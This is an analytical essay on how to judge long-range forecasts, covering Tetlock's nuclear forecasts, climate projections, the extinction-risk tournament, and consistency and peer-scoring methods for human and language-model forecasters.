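The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts that avoided most of these problems. He questioned 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some specialists in the subject and the rest well-educated generalists. They estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.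 The last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters' Brier scores with those of two simple rules. The first was to always forecast the base rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance. The second was to always forecast a probability of zero.

| Question | Years ahead | Base rate | Always zero | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
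| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear experts' skill relative to the base rate was about 50%, compared with 20% for non-experts. On border questions, experts did no better than non-experts, and skill fell from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25. The five-year nuclear scores would not have predicted these differences well. At five years, the nuclear experts only matched the rule of always predicting that nothing happens, but over 25 years the rule's score was more than twice as bad as theirs.

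The subject of a forecast mattered at least as much as its horizon. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up discussion, reports how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly picked event that happened than to a randomly picked one that did not. The figure was 97% for nuclear specialists' 25-year forecasts and 86% for forecasts of border changes only five years ahead. A good short-range record on one subject is therefore weak evidence about long-range forecasts on another.

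The nuclear result rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and two of them count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. An expert who worried about South Asia and North Korea and dismissed almost everywhere else would have scored very well. The horizons also overlap, since a correct forecast that Pakistan would test a weapon by 2002 was automatically correct for 2007 and 2022. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and that the period was calm. The forecasters answered hurriedly, at about one country a minute, on a scale that allowed nothing between 0 and 10%. About 65% of answers were zero, so the study can't show whether people can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk decades ahead.

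A single quiet period provides little evidence about forecasts of a rare catastrophe. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the non-experts gave 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better, but this should shift the odds towards them by a factor of only 0.89/0.82, or about 1.09. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts.

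The same forecasts also show that people find it hard to compound risk over time. The experts gave nuclear war a 5% chance over ten years and 40% over a century, as a steady risk implies. The non-experts gave it 13% over ten years, which would compound to 75% over a century, but they gave only 42% for the century. They may have expected the danger to fall, and group averages don't compound exactly as one person's forecasts should. But Tetlock and colleagues found the same tendency on the other questions. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised the figure too little for longer periods.

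Language-model forecasters are too new for any of their ten-year forecasts to have come due. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether an effort to prevent respiratory infections would halve the rate of colds by 2040. The system ran for five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, because all three could draw on the same published research and make the same mistake. The answer may also be hard to check in 2040 because, according to FutureSearch's forecast, the United States doesn't routinely count colds. Muehlhauser had the same difficulty checking old forecasts.

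Developers can't avoid the wait for long-range outcomes by testing a current model on Tetlock's questions, because its training data already includes the answers. They could train a new model only on text written before 1997, but it would have far less text to learn from, so its score would be an uncertain guide to how well a current model forecasts the 2050s.

### When the model is right but the inputs are wrong

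Physics best supports the premise that regularities will persist. Carbon dioxide will trap heat in 2100 by the same process as in 1970, and climate models have been forecasting its effects for long enough to be checked. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017. Ten were consistent with observations, meaning that the difference was within the margin of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

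A climate projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by using *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. For each projection they calculated

3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

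where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is the warming that the projection implies for a doubling, and it can be compared with the same figure from observations, whatever path emissions took. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections passed.

Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, with no change in temperature as the reference forecast. A few of them show why the two tests can disagree:

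| Projection | Skill for warming over time | Skill for warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 overstated later warming by 54%, mostly because it overestimated future emissions. It assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mainly because its figures for methane and the industrial gases called halocarbons were too high. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to correct for this shows that the model was about 21% too sensitive, which was within the margin of error.

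Mitchell's projection, by contrast, got the temperatures nearly right because two errors roughly cancelled out. Like several others from the 1970s, it ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made the model too sensitive. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. Anyone who had scored only the temperatures would have ranked Mitchell's model well above Hansen's, and might have trusted it for a future in which the errors no longer cancelled.

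Correcting for forcing left the average skill score unchanged at 0.69. It raised the scores of some projections and lowered those of others, including several that had benefited from offsetting errors. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that the results should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". That conclusion is reasonable for global average temperature. But all 17 projections concern the same planet and the same warming trend, and three are scenarios from Hansen's 1988 model, so they provide far fewer than 17 independent tests.

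Evaluators could separate the two kinds of error in forecasts of AI risk too. Suppose a forecaster predicts 40 serious incidents in 2030, assuming that companies will run 10 million AI agents. If they run 20 million and there are 80 incidents, the forecast was half the actual number, but the predicted rate of four per million was right. This works only if the forecaster states the assumption and the rate in advance. Otherwise, the forecaster could blame any error on a wrong assumption.

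The premise is weakest where AI differs from climate. A new AI model may fail in different ways from the last one, whereas the physics of carbon dioxide doesn't change when emissions rise. The rate of four incidents per million agents could therefore be right in 2028 and badly wrong in 2030, even if the forecaster predicted the number of agents perfectly.

### What a tournament on extinction risk found

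The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed partly to test whether short-range accuracy is linked to long-range forecasts. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some superforecasters and others specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered questions about the next few years and about threats to humanity over the rest of the century, and were rewarded for persuading one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

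Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If one group had been much more accurate on the questions that resolved early, that might have been a reason to give its long-range figure more weight.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled, on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall. Their early records therefore give no reason to prefer either the 3% or the 0.38% forecast.

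Short-range skill may still matter despite this result. The more accurate people within each group could have leaned towards higher or lower estimates, and an average over the whole group would hide this. Luck in the early scores would also make such a link look weaker than it is. If half the variation in people's scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.4 between accuracy and long-range estimates would appear as about 0.28. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the organisers' plan to keep following the same people's accuracy by comparing forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050, but the last comparison will come too late for most decisions about AI.

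The superforecasters clearly underestimated AI progress in competition mathematics. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, they gave only a 2.3% probability to AI achieving a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in 2025. Events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, but this result alone would favor a forecaster who had said 20% over them by a likelihood ratio of nearly nine.

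The mistake should raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk if the estimate was low because they thought AI would take many decades to become powerful. But if they expected people to keep control of even very powerful AI, faster progress in mathematics is little evidence that they were wrong. One early question can therefore matter more than the other 37, but only if it concerns the reason for the disagreement.

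### Whether AI catastrophe has a reference class

The premise that checkable questions resemble uncheckable ones is the hardest to defend in forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters usually start from a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. Tetlock argues that even events that seem unique can have a reference class. In 2015, no country had ever left the euro, but forecasters judging whether Greece would leave could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency.

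Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human extinction caused by AI is much less like any past event. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also see no reliable theory to use instead. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the probabilities for AI extinction as guesses because forecasters have neither relevant past cases nor a theory.

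They don't think a good record on other questions makes those guesses credible. Nobody should believe a forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, even if that person has predicted many elections correctly. This example is more extreme than most long-range forecasts because the forecaster offers no reasons. But as with the pooled forecasts of dams and banks, it is unclear whether the new question is similar enough to the old ones to be grouped with them.

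Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we can't use scores to detect forecasters who overstate very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states an event's true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

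The figure is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and a little over 100,000 questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. If evaluators asked only about events that rare, a little over 1,000 questions would be enough. Evaluators could therefore detect a general habit of overstating small risks.

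The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that decisions need some estimate of the risk. A company that releases a system implies a limit on the risk even if it names no figure. A reader's comment under their essay similarly argues that if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They allow that forecasts may help companies, but they object to governments using the estimates to justify costly restrictions, which they think need reasons the public can examine. They want governments to choose policies that would be useful across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. The commenter adds that the policies should also work if the risk is high.

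Companies can look for such options too. Suppose a company would accept at most a 1 in 300 chance of catastrophe from a full release, which lies between the AI forecaster's estimate of 1 in 1,000 and the sceptic's 1 in 100. A limited release might bring half the benefit but risk only a tenth of the loss. If the probability of catastrophe stayed the same, the acceptable limit would rise fivefold to 1 in 60, and the company could go ahead on either estimate. It would still need a reason to believe that the true probability wasn't higher than both.

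### Early questions that bear on late ones

Forecasters can shorten the wait by finding *intermediate indicators*, early questions whose answers should change the long-range forecast. Let *L* be the long-range event and *E* the early one. A consistent forecaster's probabilities satisfy

P(*L*) = P(*E*) × P(*L* if *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*L* if not *E*).

An indicator is useful if *E* is uncertain and the two conditional probabilities are far apart. For the Brier score, the expected improvement in the long-range forecast from learning the answer is

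P(*E*) × P(not *E*) × [P(*L* if *E*) − P(*L* if not *E*)]².

Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that an AI system will cause at least 1,000 deaths by 2040, and is considering two early questions:

| Early question | Chance of "yes" | Long-range forecast if "yes" | Long-range forecast if "no" | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI agent disable a safety control at a working power station by 2028? | 20% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.0009 |
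| Will an AI system pass a certain mathematics test by 2028? | 50% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 0.000025 |

The probabilities are invented, but they show how much the choice of question matters. The power-station question is worth 36 times as much as the mathematics test, even though its answer is easier to guess. Evaluators who considered only how uncertain a question was and how easily it could be checked would prefer the mathematics test.

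Even the better question would remove only about 2% of the initial uncertainty of 0.0384 (0.04 × 0.96). Several good indicators could remove more if they didn't all measure the same thing. The calculation also depends on the forecaster's own conditional probabilities being right. In 2028, everyone will learn whether an agent disabled a control, but the claim that such an event raises the chance of a catastrophe to 10% will remain untested.

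Indicators can also help to choose between forecasters who disagree. Suppose the AI forecaster gives the power-station event a 5% chance and the sceptic gives it 30%. If the event happens, the odds between them shift by a factor of six in the sceptic's favour. If it doesn't, they shift by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, in the AI forecaster's favour. The shift should affect their long-range forecasts only if they disagree about both events for the same reason. They should write down in advance how each answer would change their long-range figures, so that the loser can't dismiss the question as irrelevant afterwards.

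Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones, but warn that the easiest ones to check may have little practical importance. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, defined by performance in graduate examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it means little for policy, because examination results don't even show whether AI can replace workers. They suggest forecasting economic and social effects instead, such as changes in employment or military spending on AI, although these are harder to define and measure.

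## Tests that need no outcome

Intermediate indicators shorten the wait for evidence, but evaluators would still have to wait until 2028 to learn whether an AI agent had disabled a power station's safety control. Without waiting, they can test whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other and whether it revises them sensibly, or score its forecasts against those of other forecasters instead of against events.

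### How contradictory forecasts lose money

In a consistency check, an evaluator asks a forecaster several related questions separately and compares the answers with a rule of probability. The chance that a dam will fail next year and the chance that it won't must add up to 100%. The chance that it fails and floods a town can't exceed the chance that it fails. For any two events *A* and *B*,

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* if *A*).

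If a forecaster breaks these rules, an opponent can bet against it and win whatever happens. Suppose the forecaster treats its probabilities as fair prices, so it will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if an event it considers 60% likely happens. It gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning. The opponent sells it a ticket on each outcome, for £1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket wins, so the opponent pays out £1 and the forecaster loses 10p either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

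Conditional forecasts can lose money in the same way. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI agent will disable a safety control, a 10% chance of a catastrophe if that happens, and a 5% chance that both will happen. The first two figures imply only 2% for both. The opponent makes three trades at the forecaster's prices:

- sells a £1 ticket on both events for 5p
- buys a £1 ticket on the catastrophe for 10p, refundable if no agent disables a control
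- buys a ticket for 2p that pays 10p if an agent disables a control.

These trades cost the opponent 7p at the start.

| What happens | Opponent receives | Opponent pays out | Profit after the initial 7p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control disabled | 10p (refund) | 0 | 3p |
| Control disabled, no catastrophe | 10p | 0 | 3p |
| Both | £1.10 | £1 | 3p |

The profit is always the gap between 5% and 2%.

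Small contradictions are unavoidable, since a language model's answer varies from one run to the next. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore measured how large each contradiction was. Their *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit that an opponent could guarantee in a market whose payments follow the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p* and its negation the probability *q*, the metric is

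−2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)].

The metric is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1%, whose sum is also ten points from 100%, it is 0.057, because the metric is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. They also used a *frequentist metric*, which measures how unlikely the contradiction would be to arise by chance if a forecaster simulated the world many times and reported how often each event occurred.

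Even the arbitrage metric is too lenient for catastrophic risks. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance and, when asked separately, gives "no catastrophe" a 99% chance. The second answer implies a risk of 1 in 100, so the forecaster holds both the AI forecaster's view and the sceptic's. Yet the forecaster passes, because the metric is only 0.0047. An evaluator who cares about a tenfold difference in a small risk needs a much stricter threshold.

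### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, with and without instructions to reason step by step. They used ten kinds of check on two sets of questions, one from forecasting platforms and the other generated from news articles. All the questions were settled between May and August 2024, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that the forecasters with larger contradictions were less accurate:

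| Check (arbitrage metric) | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts multiply correctly | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "Both" fits within the limits set by its parts | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A forecast equals the average of its conditional forecasts | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 correlation is the highest of 40 and comes from a small group of forecasters, so luck probably contributed to it. But the conditional check had a correlation of at least 0.69 on both question sets and both metrics, which is harder to explain by luck. The averaging check, the rule that connects a long-range forecast with an early indicator, was a poor guide on the news questions by either metric.

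More capable models may also be both more consistent and more accurate, without one causing the other. Paleka and colleagues found that errors on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the two sets. The combined arbitrage metric correlated only slightly more strongly with those scores than the exam errors did, while the combined frequentist metric had correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

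They also wrote 900 questions that will be settled by 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them, which evaluators can use to compare forecasters today. But the evidence that more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate comes from questions settled within a few months. Nobody can test whether this holds over several years until the longer-range questions are settled.

A forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. If it answers 50% to every question, it passes the negation check and the averaging check, although it fails the multiplication check because 50% of 50% is 25%. Paleka and colleagues also tried adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts passed more of the checks used to adjust them, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate.

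Later work shows that forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 with web search still contradicted itself. Its squared error on the negation check averaged 0.047, equivalent to a gap of about 22 percentage points. When they asked an untrained language model to reconcile related forecasts, it removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model they trained for the task removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but the Brier score improvement fell to 2.7% when the model could not read the forecaster's reasoning. The training also used questions with known outcomes, so the gain in accuracy did not come from consistency alone.

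Consistency checks are most useful when no one is skilled enough to grade the answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) showed that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to board positions that were equivalent under the rules. A person who can't beat the engine can still see that at least one of those evaluations is wrong. The researchers also found that GPT-4 forecast some sports records getting worse over time, which is impossible.

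### Whether revisions are predictable

A rational forecaster's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts it might make later, weighted by how likely each one is. If a forecaster at 30% expects to be at 36% next month, it already has a reason to say 36%.

The size of the revisions can also be tested. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare two quantities. Let *p*₀ be the first forecast and *p*ₜ the forecast after *t* revisions, with *T* revisions in all:

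movement = Σ (*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁)²

uncertainty removed = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*_T(1 − *p*_T).

For a rational forecaster, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. For a single revision, the average movement is the average of *p*₁² minus *p*₀², because the average of *p*₁ is *p*₀. Expanding the formula for uncertainty reduction and averaging gives the same result.

In the power-station example, the 4% forecast has a 20% chance of moving to 10% and an 80% chance of moving to 2.5%, so its expected value remains 4%. The average movement is 0.2 × 0.06² + 0.8 × 0.015² = 0.0009, and the average uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.0384 to 0.0375.

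Suppose another forecaster gives 30%, 60%, 30%, 60% and 30% in successive months. The movement is 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, but the forecaster is as uncertain at the end as at the start. A rational forecaster could occasionally do this because of conflicting news. If movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty on average over many questions, the forecaster is overreacting. A forecaster that becomes nearly certain after very little movement is underreacting.

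*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the test of direction to language models by fitting a straight line to a model's revisions against its initial probabilities. The slope should be zero. A positive slope means high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model's reasoning mostly reinforces its initial forecasts.

Tests of revisions still need many cases when the event is rare. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated disasters a 4% chance of happening within ten years, with the risk spread evenly. If a disaster hasn't happened after five years, the right forecast for it is about 2%. A rational forecaster will therefore lower about 98% of such forecasts and raise the other 2% to 100% because the disaster has happened. There is a 36% chance that none of the 50 happens in the first five years. An evaluator would then see 50 downward revisions and might wrongly conclude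 that the forecaster always starts too high.

A forecaster that never changes its forecasts passes both tests, since its movement and the uncertainty removed are both zero. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares a model's revision after a piece of news with the change in human forecasts, which could reveal such a forecaster. But this comparison uses human forecasters as the standard, and they may have misjudged the news.

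### Consistent at 1 in 10 and at 1 in 10,000

Two forecasters can pass every one of these tests and still differ a thousandfold about a catastrophe:

| Question | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a catastrophe? | 10% | 0.01% |
| Will there be no catastrophe? | 90% | 99.99% |
| If there is one, will a cyberattack start it? | 50% | 50% |
| Will a cyberattack start a catastrophe? | 5% | 0.005% |
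| Will there be one, given new evidence that is three times as likely if one is coming? | 25% | 0.03% |

No opponent can guarantee a profit by betting against either forecaster, and both respond correctly to the new evidence. The rules of probability limit how a forecaster's probabilities relate to one another, but they don't fix the overall level of risk. A failed check therefore proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but forecasts that pass may all be wrong.

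Checks can still expose an understated risk if the evaluator asks about its parts. Suppose forecaster B also gives a 2% chance that an AI agent will disable a safety control and a 5% chance of a catastrophe if that happens. These figures imply a risk of at least 0.1%, ten times B's stated total of 0.01%, so B has to change at least one of the three answers. If B didn't consider this route when it gave the total, it has reason to raise the total. But B could also make the answers consistent by lowering the 5% to 0.5%.

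### Scoring people against one another

Evaluators can also use other people's answers in place of the missing outcome. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) explains the idea behind this approach, called *peer prediction*. Truthful and informative answers help predict the state of the world, so they should also help predict what other informed people will answer.

In 2004 Drazen Prelec published the *Bayesian truth serum*, one of the best-known versions. All respondents give their own answer to a question and predict what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then scores

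ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Respondents also earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions. Suppose that 30% of engineers answer that a dam is unsafe, when the engineers had predicted 20% on average. "Unsafe" scores ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, while "safe" scores ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13, although most of them chose it.

The truth serum rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An engineer who believes the dam is unsafe will usually expect more engineers to share that view than those who disagree would predict. The honest answer is therefore the one the engineer expects to be more common than the group predicts. This argument assumes a large group whose members start with the same background beliefs and then form their opinions from separate pieces of evidence. *Reciprocal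 Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which the truth serum made answers to online surveys more honest, but honest answers can still be wrong.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues propose a simpler method for questions such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. An organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. The organiser pays forecasters more the closer their forecasts are to the other team's median. Forecasters who expect the other team to research the question carefully should do the same and state the most accurate figure they can.

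However, everyone could also agree on a careless answer. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they give the same estimate of pandemic deaths. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Anna always does the careful work, and Bob and Charlie know that someone does, their best choice is to do it too. This works only if everyone who does the careful work expects the others to reach the same answer.

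Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Each forecaster sees evidence pointing to a value that equals the truth plus a random error. The errors are independent and average zero. A forecaster who states *f* loses

*α*(*f* − truth)² + *π*(*f* − average of the other forecasts)² + cost of effort,

where *α* is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and *π* is the size of the prize. The forecaster's best guess of the truth and best guess of the others' average are both the value that their own evidence points to. Stating that value therefore serves both aims, and a bigger prize encourages more research.

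The errors must be independent. If all the evidence were wrong by the same amount, every forecaster would still report what the evidence indicated. The forecasts would agree just as closely and earn the same prizes, but they would all be wrong by that amount.

Forecasters may also ignore private information, such as an obscure foreign-language article, because the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of the other team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

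In June 2021 they tested the method in a randomised experiment on questions with answers. Participants recruited online forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. Karger and colleagues told one group that they would score its forecasts against the outcomes, and another that they would compare its forecasts with those of a panel of superforecasters. They told a control group that nobody would score its forecasts. The errors below are relative to the control group's average, so lower figures are better:

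| Group | People | Median error, central estimate | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters, scored against outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Central estimates were about as accurate under reciprocal scoring as under ordinary scoring, and both groups beat the control group. On the full range of estimates, ordinary scoring did somewhat better (*p* = 0.03). The experiment is good evidence that people try harder when they expect to be compared with skilled forecasters. But the participants were forecasting familiar quantities less than four weeks ahead, with plenty of recent data.

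A second study was closer to the method's intended use. In summer 2020, two teams of twelve experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies, alone or in combination, would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Nobody could check most of these estimates, because they concerned policies that the government might never adopt. The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 were similar, with a correlation of 0.83.

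The forecasters also estimated total deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The two teams had not communicated, but both could read the same epidemiological models and news reports, so they could easily make the same mistake. Later research supported parts of their ranking, such as the low value of banning only large gatherings, but gave weaker support to their top single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

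In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of about 15%. Even so, *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends the method for extinction risks, as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, because feedback on those risks arrives slowly.

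### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, traders receive money when the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that needs no outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the organiser scores all the others against the final forecast. If the final forecast is *r*, a forecaster who moves the market from *p* to *q* earns

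*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

A forecaster who raises the probability from 4% to 6% earns 0.022 if the final forecast is 10% and loses 0.013 if it is 2%. Forecasters who repeat the previous forecast earn nothing. The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so under the design's assumptions their forecast contains more information than any earlier one.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters share background beliefs, that their private evidence is independent given the outcome, and that each adds at least a minimum amount of new information, *δ*. A forecaster's ability to mislead the final forecaster then shrinks at least as fast as (1 − *δ*)ᵏ, where *k* is the number of later forecasters whose evidence the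 final forecaster can use.

The market has little experimental support so far, and Srinivasan and colleagues call for tests. They also warn that the probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to obtain this way. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which was right 75% of the time. The replications took too long, so the organisers paid traders at the market's final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so the market's accuracy doesn't show that self-settling markets work.

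### When the forecasters are copies

Running a thousand copies of a language model costs much less than recruiting a thousand experts, so a company might be tempted to score its AI forecasters against one another. Each copy's forecast can be written as

forecast = truth + shared error + individual error.

An error shared by copies of the same model cancels out when one copy's forecast is subtracted from another's. Under reciprocal scoring, copies with tiny individual errors would score almost perfectly, however large their shared error. They could do this without contacting the other team to cheat, because the same model given the same question tends to take the same shortcuts.

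A self-settling market could even pay copies of the same forecaster for being wrong. Suppose the market stands at 1 in 100, which is correct, and the first copy moves it to 1 in 1,000. If all the later copies agree, the final forecast is 1 in 1,000 and the first copy earns 0.0067. It would lose 0.0141 on average if the market paid according to real outcomes. Copies with the same evidence break the assumption that every forecaster brings new information, so *δ* is zero and (1 − *δ*)ᵏ stays at 1 however many copies join. In the truth serum, identical copies that also predict one another's answers correctly would all score ln(1/1) = 0, which gives no warning that they are wrong.

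*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* proposes evaluating language models by peer prediction and argues that the method resists a model's attempts to mislead its evaluators. The method offers less protection against an honest mistake that all the models share.

Models from different companies share mistakes too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from Metaculus. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". But the figure overstates how much their mistakes overlap, because Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who both gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors without having made a mistake.

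Metaculus users' accuracy on the same questions gives a rough idea of how much luck matters. Their Brier score was 0.084, compared with about 0.175 for the models. Even if the users' whole score were due to luck, the models' mistakes would have a correlation of about 0.5. As with repeated runs of one model, averaging can't remove the shared part, so adding similar models could reduce the variance of their mistakes by half at most.

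Questions with known answers give clearer evidence, because their answers don't depend on chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, so shared errors may persist as models improve.

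Forecasting systems built by separate research groups can make similar errors. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), averaging the 28 models that contributed to an American forecast of COVID-19 reduced the error by 34% relative to a simple baseline. The reduction would have been 97% if the models' errors had been independent and unbiased.

Mixing different models helps somewhat. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that, on Metaculus questions from 2025, the best way to use five forecasts was to divide them among four models. But *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, which is different from spread among the estimates. A company could make copies of a model disagree by adding random noise to their answers, but the average would still contain the error they share.

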